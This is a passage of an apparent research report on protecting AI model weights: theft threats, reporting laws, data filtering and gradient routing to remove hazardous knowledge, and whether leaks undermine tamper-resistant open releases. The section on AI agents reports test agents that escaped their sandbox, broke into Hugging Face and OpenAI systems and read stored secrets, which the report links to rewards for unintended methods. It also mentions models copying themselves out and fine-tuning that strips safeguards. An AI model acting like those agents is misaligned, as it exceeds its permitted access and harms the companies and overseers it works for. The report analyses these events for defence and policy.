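That weakness matters most when customers run a closed model in their own buildings, as some banks and governments prefer to do. The developer then depends on the chip's defences and the customer's honesty. Mistral relied only on the customer's honesty when it shared the model that leaked as miqu. The Fireworks AI intrusions showed that criminals can reach unfinished models through a hosting company.

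Contractors can expose a model without holding its weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the group that reached Claude Mythos in April 2026 used access that Anthropic had given an outside contractor. The group did not get a copy of the model, but a company that loses track of who can use its model may also have trouble tracking who can access its weights.

### What capable AI agents change

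RAND's categories assume that skilled attackers are scarce and expensive, but AI agents weaken that assumption. In an earlier RAND study, people who used language models on hacking exercises did not perform significantly better than people who didn't, and they almost never solved the harder exercises. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) found that by April 2026 agents had made offensive skills much more widely available, even to people with no special expertise.

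An attacker with an OC2 budget may therefore be able to do some of what used to take an OC3 team. The change is probably smaller at the top of the scale, because a state's advantages also include legal cover, human spies and the ability to intercept communications. The change also affects some defences more than others. Agents can search software for flaws faster than people can, but they can't send data any faster through a cable limited to one megabit per second.

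The most capable models are also more tempting to steal. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* said the incentives to steal the company's weights had risen significantly. Defenders with early access can use the model to repair their systems, but this helps only if they finish before attackers have a similar one. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, expected open-weight models to take about six months to catch up at finding flaws.

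An agent can also be a threat from inside the company that built it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The agents broke out of their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company whose disclosure appears above. OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete their tests, and found that its training may have reinforced such behaviour by rewarding agents that succeeded through unintended methods.

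Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* summarises OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems. A monitoring tool had raised an alert in late June, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test.

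Neither company has reported that the agents took model weights. OpenAI's report came about a month after the intrusion, so it is better evidence that no weights were taken than an early notice would be. The incident is still worrying for weight security because the agents gained high-level access at a frontier developer without help from a hostile state or a disloyal employee. Thiergart and colleagues describe a distinct kind of insider threat, a model that tries to copy itself out. They expect many defences against states to work against it too, but their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for it.

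AI also helped the defenders. Hugging Face used language models to detect the intrusion and then to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a job that would normally have taken days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused to process the attack data, so it ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

### Legal duties to protect weights and report theft

California, New York and the European Union all address weight security, but they differ on whether a developer must report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

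| Rules | Protecting the weights | Which thefts a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers cybersecurity for unreleased weights | Those that result in death or bodily injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers must publish and follow a similar framework | "Critical safety incidents", which the amended Act appears to define much as California does | 72 hours |
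| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 | Signatories must say which attackers they defend against, including at least non-state outsiders and insiders, and adopt suitable measures | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights | 5 days |

Under SB 53, a developer that discovers a foreign intelligence service has copied its best model may not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident, because nobody has been injured. The EU code would cover the same theft. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but the EU's AI Act separately requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the buildings that house them. Reporting deadlines under such rules start only when the developer learns of the incident, so they don't apply to a theft that goes unnoticed.

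None of the three sets of rules requires a particular RAND level or obliges a company to withstand a state. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared four ways to raise security standards, drawing on rules for industries such as nuclear power and chemicals. They rated government-enforced standards, with inspections and government-run break-in tests, as the most likely to protect against states and the most expensive for developers. They expected self-regulation to cost companies the least but to leave security uneven across the industry. An attacker who wants any capable model without safeguards could then target the least protected developer.

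## Can a model that is never meant for release be made safer to lose?

A developer that cannot rule out theft could try to limit what a thief would gain. A safeguard that withstands fine-tuning in a published model should also withstand it in a stolen one.

Researchers at Anthropic have tested two ways of building such a safeguard into a closed model. One is to filter the training data, and the other is to confine hazardous knowledge to a part of the network and delete that part. These methods are harder to adopt because Anthropic sells access to some of the abilities they would remove.

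### Filtering weapons material at Anthropic

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes removing material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. A classifier scored every document for harmfulness, and the team discarded those above a threshold.

The team compared six ways of scoring documents. It had no labelled examples, so it created artificial ones by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer harmless science questions and a helpful-only version answer hazardous questions from WMDP. The best classifier on these documents was Sonnet itself, prompted with a description of the forbidden content. It scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 means that a classifier catches every hazardous document and flags no harmless ones. Running Sonnet over the whole training set would have cost too much, so the team used a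 much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94. Adding Sonnet as a second step made the filter worse, and a model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained without filtering. The team suspected that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents.

They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples in each. At the chosen threshold, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed

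(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 33%

of the knowledge that the test could detect. The team found no significant loss in general knowledge, ordinary chemistry and biology, code or prose. Results for mathematics were noisier.

This is a modest start toward limiting the harm from a stolen model. Filtering left two-thirds of the measurable knowledge in the model, and the unfiltered model had little of it to begin with. Chen and colleagues also left fine-tuning attacks to future work, although O'Brien and colleagues were testing such attacks on their own filtered models at about the same time.

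Filtering also creates new things to steal. For one of the six methods, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a "canary" model on hazardous documents to flag any text it predicted much better than an ordinary model did. The discarded documents are also a risk, because the filter collects data that an attacker would otherwise struggle to find. A thief who took both the filtered model and the discarded documents would have much less work to do, so the developer has to delete the documents or guard them as closely as the weights.

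### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Filters miss some hazardous text and flag some harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of its targets, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Filters can also miss a hazardous paragraph inside an otherwise harmless document.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a different approach, in which the model reads everything but the training program controls which weights learn from each text. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. A gradient is the calculated direction in which to adjust each weight, and masking sets some of these adjustments to zero. The method has six steps:

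1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the hazardous subject.
2. A classifier sorts the training text into hazardous, clearly harmless and unlabelled.
3. On hazardous text, the whole network makes predictions, but only the reserved weights learn from them.
4. On clearly harmless text, the program switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
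5. On unlabelled text, every weight learns as usual.
6. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

In practice, once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, they also absorb most of what the model learns from unlabelled text about it, which limits how much hazardous knowledge reaches the rest of the network. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish standing in for hazardous knowledge. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

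For a more realistic test, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to one another) and 64 of 4,096 other units for that knowledge. They compared this method with two ways of filtering the training data: a weak filter that removed only biology articles, and a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

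The table shows how much less training an ordinary model would need to match a filtered one, so a high percentage means a large loss. Negative numbers are gains, which occurred because the training time freed by filtering went to other subjects.

| Method | Loss in biology | Loss in neighbouring subjects | Loss in general knowledge | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |
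| Weak filter | About 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | About 95% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |

An older unlearning method, applied after training, failed after only 13 million tokens. Masking resisted relearning about as well as strict filtering and preserved more of the neighbouring subjects. Its advantage over the weak filter is less clear. Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge but weakened the model much more in medicine and chemistry, which a company with customers in the life sciences would notice.

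The 92 million tokens are about two-thirds of all the biology text in the data set, so relearning the subject was close to learning it from scratch. But they are only 2.5% of the full data set, so a thief would still save most of the cost of pretraining.

Shilov and colleagues measured only how well these models predicted text, because the models were too small to answer hazardous-biology questions meaningfully. They also expect the method, like filtering, to be vulnerable to hazardous text in the prompt.

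One training run can also produce two models, because the developer can keep a full copy from before the deletion. With the settings used in the main test, that copy already had an 85% loss in biology. Looser settings reduced this to 30%, but they also reduced the loss after deletion from 99% to 88%. The developer therefore has to give up some safety in the restricted copy to make the full copy useful for biology.

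### Larger experiments in 2026

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the main successor, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which the company AE Studio developed with collaborators at Anthropic. GRAM adds a separate module to the network for each hazardous subject. In the paper's realistic test, a model with 800 million parameters had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. Each module learned from every batch of text on its subject, while the shared weights learned from about half of those batches. After training, the developer could switch each of the four modules on or off separately, giving 16 possible combinations.

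With a module deleted, the model predicted text on that subject about as poorly as a model trained on filtered data. When half of the training data had no labels, GRAM removed more of the model's ability than filtering did. The model then predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. However, the missing labels were random, and a real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of document.

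The team trained models of up to 5 billion parameters and found that the relative loss in removed subjects grew with size. Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at those subjects in absolute terms, which is what matters to a thief. The simulated attacker also had only about half a million tokens of hazardous text, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, and the team expects an attacker with more of this text to recover some of the knowledge.

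Other researchers have refined filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens, so a developer can keep the rest of a useful document. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, it made training about 7,000 times less efficient at teaching medicine. That figure applies to training on the filtered data, so a thief with medical texts would not necessarily need 7,000 times as much computing. In October, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tested gradient routing on models of up to 32 billion parameters. But it added small trainable parts to pretrained models, so it could not keep hazardous knowledge out of the original weights.

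There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a frontier model with removable hazardous knowledge. Anthropic writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not applied GRAM to any production model and is not sure it ever will.

Some developers filter hazardous data from large models. OpenAI wrote in its model card for gpt-oss that it had reused filters for weapons material from GPT-4o, a closed frontier model in 2024. It is unknown how much this reduced what a thief could get from GPT-4o. Anthropic's recent system cards mention filtering only in general terms. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) lists classifiers, access controls and security for the weights among its protections against known biological and chemical weapons, but does not list data filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content,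 and leaves more tailored filtering for individual harms to future models.

### Customers who need the hazardous knowledge

The main obstacle to keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model is commercial and scientific demand for it. A vaccine researcher may need the same virology as someone designing a weapon, and a company that protects computer networks needs to know how attackers break in. AI laboratories want to serve these customers, so they want at least one set of weights that contains this knowledge.

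Anthropic currently serves Mythos users the same weights as Fable users, since Mythos is Fable with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted security teams can also apply for advanced abilities on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. A thief could therefore target several sets of weights, some of which also run the general products.

Unvetted users also want help with biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that two months after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85% because the filters were stopping too much harmless work, though it continued to block virology and toxicology. A developer can change a hosted model's filter in this way within weeks, but restoring knowledge that was missing from the weights would take much longer.

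A developer could split the model into a general version that lacks the hazardous knowledge and a full version that it guards much more closely. Most customers might barely notice the difference. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, even though Anthropic had deliberately made them overcautious.

A small group of vetted users is also easier to serve from a closely guarded building. As calculated earlier, a connection limited to one megabit per second could carry about 600 conversations at once, which is far too few for a public chatbot but might be enough for a programme serving a few hundred virologists. Splitting the model would also limit the harm from some mistakes. Anthropic's biology filters failed to run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, and the model behind them still had its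 hazardous knowledge. The same mistake would have been far less serious if the model had lacked that knowledge.

The benefit depends on how the developer splits the model. GRAM keeps the hazardous part small. Each module in the 800-million-parameter model had 49.2 million parameters, about 6% as many as the ordinary model. At the same proportion, a module in a one-terabyte model would take up about 60 gigabytes. A thief could send it over a one-megabit connection in under six days, compared with 93 days for the whole model, and could take the rest from the less protected public servers. The full model's size would slow the thief only if the developer guarded the shared weights as closely as the module, which is impractical if those weights also run the public product. Two separately trained models would avoid this problem, since neither contains a part that completes the other, but they would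 cost far more.

The guarded version would also be the obvious target for a state that wanted the hazardous knowledge. Anthropic says in the Mythos 5 card that a highly capable state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unrestricted biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. It also says it does not currently believe such states are prioritising this. Splitting the model would make theft harder, but how much harder depends on how much better the company can protect a small service than a large one, and on whether it keeps the service small. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it recently expanded its vetting programmes for biology and cybersecurity.

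Keeping some knowledge separate from the general model therefore helps most clearly against people who take whatever they can reach, such as criminals who break into a hosting company or an employee with access only to the general model. They would get a very capable model, but not the knowledge the developer kept elsewhere.

### Facts are easier to leave out than skills

Filtering training data works best when the hazardous knowledge is a set of specific facts. The steps for making a particular chemical agent appear in a limited number of documents, often with distinctive terms, so a developer can remove those documents and keep most of the chemistry data. A model that was not trained on them may have difficulty working out the steps.

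Finding a flaw in software, by contrast, requires reading code, working out what it really does and noticing where the programmer made a wrong assumption, which is much the same as fixing an ordinary bug. A model trained without any hacking manuals could still find flaws, unless the developer also removed much of what makes it good at programming. Even filters around a hosted model have trouble separating the search for vulnerabilities from ordinary debugging. Anthropic allows every user of Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code but restricts other kinds of security work.

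GRAM's cybersecurity module is weak evidence against this. The module was trained on security research papers, while what the model learned from general programming code stayed in the shared weights. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting such papers, but Roland and colleagues did not test whether it also made the model worse at breaking into computers.

Expertise in biology includes skills as well as facts. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that hazardous and harmless scientific tasks share vocabulary and patterns of reasoning, so removing a model's ability to do the former can damage its ability to do the latter. Anthropic was concerned partly that Mythos 5 could combine knowledge from several fields and save experts substantial time. Removing documents about weapons would reduce that ability less than it would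 reduce the model's recall of a recipe. The online discussion *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually* raises the related problem that future models may be able to work out the missing knowledge for themselves. A model with a search tool may look some of it up.

Filtering still has one advantage against theft because it works best on facts about known weapons, and those facts stay dangerous long after a stolen model's ability to find software flaws has lost much of its value.

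### Encryption and watermarks after a theft

If a model lacks certain knowledge, any stolen copy lacks it too. Most other protections for closed weights either stop working once a thief has a readable copy or only help the developer recognise the stolen copy.

| Measure | What it does before a theft | What it does once the thief can read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Makes copied files useless without the key | Nothing |
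| Confidential computing | Hides the weights from whoever operates the machine | Nothing |
| Watermark added to answers | Helps identify text from the hosted model | Nothing, if the thief runs the model without the watermarking program |
| Fingerprint trained into the model | May deter a thief who plans to sell access | Can identify the model if the developer can send it questions |
| Different mark in each copy | May deter recipients from leaking | Can show whose copy leaked if the file surfaces |

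Encryption protects the weights on a lost drive or a stolen backup very well. But processors calculate with readable numbers, so the developer has to decrypt the weights before using them. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers are far too slow for a frontier model. An intruder who copies the decrypted weights from a running server, or steals the key along with the files, gets around the encryption. Someone who has only the encrypted files can keep them in case the key leaks later, so the developer's best response is to encrypt its own copies with a new key and destroy the old one.

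Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while they are in use. The processor measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key built into the chip. The developer's key server checks the signature and releases the decryption key only to approved software. The processor then decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

This check depends on the chip's own key staying secret. In October 2025, Jalen Chuang, Daniel Genkin and colleagues published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment costing less than $1,000 attached to a server's memory, they recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD processors and used them to forge the signed proof, which also undermined Nvidia's protection for AI chips. The attack requires physical access, so the threat comes mainly from dishonest operators and intruders inside the building, who are among the people confidential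 computing is supposed to keep out.

Watermarks do a different job, and there are several kinds. A text watermark slightly changes how the next token is picked, leaving a statistical pattern that a detector can find. The code that does this is usually separate from the weights, so a thief can leave it out. A trained fingerprint, such as the secret passphrase mentioned earlier, is part of the weights. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), Jiashu Xu and colleagues found that such fingerprints could survive substantial fine-tuning, so a thief who only removed the refusals might leave one in place.

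A developer can also slightly change the weights in each copy it shares, to trace leaks like that of miqu. This works best when many partners have their own copies. If an intruder takes the weights from the developer's central storage, the developer can tell from the mark where the file came from, but not who took it. A fingerprint that is checked by querying the model is no use against an intelligence service that runs the model on its own machines, because the developer can't query it there.

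## How far do leaks and theft limit what tamper-resistant open releases can achieve?

If an equally capable model leaked to the public, a tamper-resistant release would stop protecting anyone, because people could use the leaked model instead. But such leaks have been rare, and if they continue at rates consistent with the record so far, a durable safeguard would keep most of its value over two years. Private theft reduces that value much less than a public leak does. Developers who lawfully publish comparable models without durable safeguards probably matter more than leaks, as do people who defeat a safeguard once and share the result.

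### The cheapest-route argument

The case against relying on tamper resistance has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person who wants a particular ability from an AI model takes the cheapest route to it.
2. Tamper resistance raises the cost of one route only, which is to download the protected model and change its weights.
3. Tamper resistance therefore protects against that person only while no comparable unprotected weights are within their reach.

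Cost here includes skill, time and the risk of arrest as well as money. Suppose it costs a to remove an ordinary safeguard and b to remove a durable one, and the cheapest other route to the same ability costs m. As long as m is more than a, the durable safeguard raises the price of the ability by

min(b, m) − a

Each improvement to a safeguard makes the ability it blocks more expensive to obtain, as long as removing the safeguard costs less than getting the ability another way. Once the two costs are equal, further improvement achieves nothing, because people switch to the other route. A public leak can reduce the cost of that route to the cost of running the leaked files.

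### Do people take the cheapest route?

Professional criminals seem able to use strong models without stealing the weights or paying for hardware, by hijacking companies' AI accounts. Greig reports that this business is maturing, with some groups breaking into accounts and others reselling the access.

Bengio and colleagues write that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models. They also consider removing a model from hosting sites a significant barrier to casual malicious users, even though motivated people can find copies elsewhere. A leaked model may therefore be out of reach for someone who has not heard of it or can't set it up. Durable safeguards can achieve more against these people than the argument from leaks and theft implies.

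It can also be too optimistic, because people can combine routes. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes that attackers will have both a weaker open model without safeguards and a stronger hosted model that refuses harmful requests. The paper presents this as a threat model, not as an observation. If the assumption holds, an attacker could give the harmless-looking parts of a project to the hosted model and the rest to the open one, and would not need an unprotected model capable of the whole project.

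### One person can pay for everyone

Tamper resistance mainly affects one way of obtaining a model without safeguards, which is to modify openly released weights. It does nothing about stolen accounts, leaked files or the fine-tuning services that some companies offer for their closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that researchers have used such a service to remove safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model.

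But the premise assumes that every attacker has to do the work of tampering, when in practice only the first one does. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides attackers into four tiers. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers can fine-tune on a single server, professional teams can retrain a whole model, and the best-resourced attackers have as much money, data and computing power as a model developer. A team from one of the upper tiers can remove a safeguard and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download.

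There is good evidence that people remove ordinary safeguards from open models and share the results. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable these safeguards. Nobody knows whether people would share a model as readily if removing its safeguards had cost them tens of thousands of dollars. The people who leaked LLaMA and miqu gave away models worth far more than that, but they had not paid for them.

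### Comparable weights that are already public

Most unprotected weights in circulation were released lawfully. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They cite a 2024 estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

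An ability that closed models had two years ago is therefore probably already available in an open model protected by nothing stronger than trained refusals. A durable safeguard on a new release can't make that ability unavailable again. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) wrote that even if future models have robust safeguards, people will continue to misuse existing models to create sexual images of real people without their consent.

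Durable safeguards can therefore make a difference only for abilities in which the protected model is ahead of every unprotected open model. A leak would also do the most damage in these areas, since nobody could get the same ability from a lawful download.

### Three attackers, before and after a leak

An example with made-up prices shows who is affected. A hobbyist has $1,000, a criminal group has $100,000 and a state has $1 billion. All three want an ability that a new open-weight model has but its safeguards block. Removing an ordinary safeguard costs $100, and removing a durable one costs $50,000. Stealing an equally capable closed model costs $10 million, but if such a model has already leaked, running it costs $100.

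| Attacker | Ordinary safeguard | Durable safeguard | Durable safeguard, after a public leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist, $1,000 | Tampers for $100 | Stopped | Runs the leaked model for $100 |
| Criminal group, $100,000 | Tampers for $100 | Tampers for $50,000 | Runs the leaked model for $100 |
| State, $1 billion | Tampers for $100 | Tampers for $50,000 | Runs the leaked model for $100 |

Before the leak, the durable safeguard stops only the hobbyist. The criminal group can still get the ability, but it has to spend half its money and might decide the ability isn't worth that much. For the state, the expense is a very small part of its budget.

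Nobody in the example steals a model. The state could afford to, but tampering is 200 times cheaper. Even if the state stole a model for another reason and kept it private, the safeguard would still stop the hobbyist. Theft affects the safeguard's value only if the thief publishes or sells the weights, or if tampering becomes more expensive than theft.

After the leak, the protected model's safeguard no longer stops anyone. The developer of the leaked model can do little about this. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) says that a developer whose weights leak, like one that publishes them, cannot shut down the systems that other people build. The protected model still has any loss of quality that its safeguard caused.

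The result depends heavily on the $50,000 price of removing the durable safeguard. If removal cost $900, the safeguard would stop none of the three. No one has measured this price for a frontier model, but the computing alone would probably cost far less than $50,000. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, which the filtered models withstood, used two chips for 17 hours, or about $100 at the rental price of $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier. Most of the $50,000 would have to go on expertise and good hazardous data, and an attacker who has the data can pass it on to others.

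The hobbyist can also gain the ability without any leak from a closed developer, if someone who has stripped the open model shares it. Suppose ten criminal groups each pay the $50,000 to remove the safeguard, and each independently has a 10% chance of publishing the stripped model. The chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A safeguard that is too expensive for most people to remove can therefore fail to stop them, if enough richer attackers remove it that one is likely to publish the stripped model.

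### How long the protection lasts

The protection in the example is worth more the longer it lasts before a leak. Suppose that leaks of an equally capable model occur at a constant rate of h per year. The chance that none has happened by time t is e^(−ht). If the release matters for T years, adding up this chance over the whole period gives the expected years of protection:

∫₀ᵀ e^(−ht) dt = (1 − e^(−hT)) ÷ h

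| Leak rate h | Chance of a leak within a year | Expected protection if T = 2 years | Expected protection if T = 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.8 years | 6.3 years |
| 0.5 | 39% | 1.3 years | 2.0 years |
| 1 | 63% | 0.9 years | 1.0 years |
| 2 | 86% | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |

The expected protection never exceeds 1/h, however long the release matters. Leaks therefore take away more protection when an ability stays dangerous for a long time. T may be only a few years for hacking but decades for a known biological weapon. If h is 0.5 per year, the safeguard would protect against that weapon for only about two years on average.

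The historical record gives only a rough estimate of h. LLaMA and miqu were each better for a while than anything people could lawfully download, and two such leaks in about four years is a rate of 0.5 a year. But both happened by early 2024, after developers had sent copies to outsiders, and there has been no comparable confirmed leak since. No complete frontier model is confirmed to have leaked, but this doesn't prove that the rate for such models is low, because even at 0.75 leaks a year there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in four years.

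At a rate of 0.5 leaks a year, a release that matters for two years keeps 63% of the protection it would have had without leaks. A developer should therefore still use the safeguard if its expected benefits, before accounting for leaks, are at least 1.6 times its cost. Removing 90% of the protection over two years would take about five leaks a year, and nothing in the record suggests that leaks are that frequent.

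Lawful competition could easily shorten the protection more than leaks do. Suppose another developer publishes an equally capable model, without a durable safeguard, six months after the protected one. The protection then ends at six months even if nothing leaks. Leaks at a rate of 0.5 per year would reduce the expected protection from 6 months to about 5.3, a loss of three weeks. Leaks become the main limit only if most developers of strong open models adopt durable safeguards.

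The formula also leaves out copies of the protected model that have had their safeguards removed. If these appear at a constant rate s, independently of leaks, h + s replaces h. With h at 0.1 and s at 0.5, the protection over two years falls from 1.8 years to 1.2.

A leaked model slightly weaker than the protected one might be enough for some purposes and useless for others, so protection would shrink gradually instead of ending on one day. Distillation can also produce partial substitutes like this without a leak. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that US agencies said in September 2026 that six AI companies based in China had used distillation on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. If companies publish models trained this way with only ordinary safeguards, some of those capabilities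 become available to everyone.

The formula also omits private theft, which ends the protection against the thief, and perhaps against the thief's customers, though the public may never know. There is also no good reason to expect a constant rate, because AI agents are making attacks cheaper while the leading developers are improving their security, and nobody knows which change is larger.

Finally, the calculation counts every protected month equally. The early months may matter more, because defenders can use them to fix software or prepare for an attack before the ability is widely available. A safeguard that lasts a year and then fails could still prevent much of the harm.

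### Is the effort futile?

Few people have argued in print that leaks make durable safeguards pointless. *The Open-Weight Paradox* applies similar reasoning to a different policy, restricting the release of open weights. It argues that such restrictions address one route to a harmful fine-tuned model but leave others open, including fine-tuning services for closed models.

That reasoning shows only that a measure is incomplete. Whether it is futile depends on how many attackers can use the remaining routes, and a company that runs a fine-tuning service can at least inspect the training data and close accounts. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises policies that restrict distribution without dealing with fine-tuning itself, but it doesn't conclude that safeguards against tampering are useless. Its criticism is a reason to want better tamper resistance.

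The claim that tamper resistance is futile is convincing for abilities that unprotected open models already have. For abilities they lack, the claim holds only if leaks are very frequent or if someone is likely to remove the protected model's safeguards and share the result. The evidence doesn't show that leaks are that frequent, and nobody has tested how likely such sharing is when a safeguard is expensive to remove.

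### Protection against people who cannot steal weights

The opposing view is that most people who would misuse a model can't steal one and have little patience for tampering, so making tampering harder prevents real harm. Casper and colleagues hold a version of this view, in which the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Bengio and colleagues point out that many users lack skill or incentive, but add that highly motivated attackers remain a concern.

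Research by RAND and others on the resources needed to steal weights from a leading developer has firmly established that few people could do it. There is much less evidence about how much harm everyone else would do with a model that lacked safeguards. If the greatest danger comes from a few competent groups, a safeguard that stops thousands of hobbyists may prevent a lot of nuisance but very few disasters. But if a model would let amateurs do what only experts can do now, stopping hobbyists is what matters. Anthropic's worry about Mythos 5.1 and known weapons, for example, concerned people with only a basic technical background.

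Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing and expertise. This somewhat weakens the case for durable safeguards, since hardware costs already keep out some of the people the safeguards would stop. But that barrier is temporary if smaller models gain the same abilities.

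### Should a developer count what others have released or lost?

Many discussions of open models use the idea of marginal risk, the extra risk that a release creates compared with what people could do without it. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it in 2024. An analyst should:

1. identify the threat and who would carry it out;
2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
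3. describe the existing defences;
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk;
5. consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for sexual images made without consent. The assessment of software flaws is now out of date because hosted models have found thousands of serious flaws, but the method is still in use. By January 2025 there was a high-level consensus on evaluating the risks of openness this way, according to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

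Marginal risk analysis counts a leaked model as part of the existing risk. A leak therefore lowers the marginal risk of the next open release, even though it makes nobody safer. A developer that considered only marginal risk could reasonably stop adding durable safeguards once a comparable model had leaked.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to make open releases depend on comparisons with earlier releases, though it accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful. It warns that the total risk could grow exponentially. For illustration, if each release raised the total risk by 5%, the risk would have doubled after 15 releases. Bengio et al. and Tse et al. also warn that small increases can accumulate.

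Developers can also undermine one another's safeguards. Suppose five companies could each publish a comparable model, and each has an independent 80% chance of giving it a durable safeguard. The chance that all five do so is 33%, and a single unprotected model is enough to give people an alternative to the protected ones. Each company could then correctly argue that its own safeguard would achieve little, but if they all acted on this, none of the models would be protected. A shared rule would avoid this, but Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer may publish an advanced model.

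Developers may have a legal reason to make their open releases tamper-resistant. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that general tort law, which covers compensation for harm, requires AI developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. They suggest that a developer could be liable if malicious people can easily adapt its model to cause critical harm. A leak of another developer's model would not obviously excuse it from that liability.

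Still, if a dangerous ability is truly available to everyone, a fixed rule that removes it from one more model inconveniences honest users and protects nobody. How much this matters depends on the safeguard. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* took little compute and did no measured damage outside biology, so a developer could reasonably do it whatever others have leaked. TAR made the model clearly worse at other subjects, which is hard to justify if a model with the same dangerous ability can be downloaded for free. A developer would also need to be confident that the leaked model is comparable, and the "numbat" upload shows how long that can remain unclear.

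Tse and colleagues take a middle position. They consider the added risk minimal when a release only repeats what is already cheap and accessible, and recommend the most intensive testing for models that exceed the closed frontier. They also want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated risk calls for a stricter threshold. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in rules that permit such releases. It released its GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then more widely through a hosted service, and finally as weights. A staged release gives defenders time to prepare before the weights are public, which helps even if the safeguards in the weights turn out to be weak.

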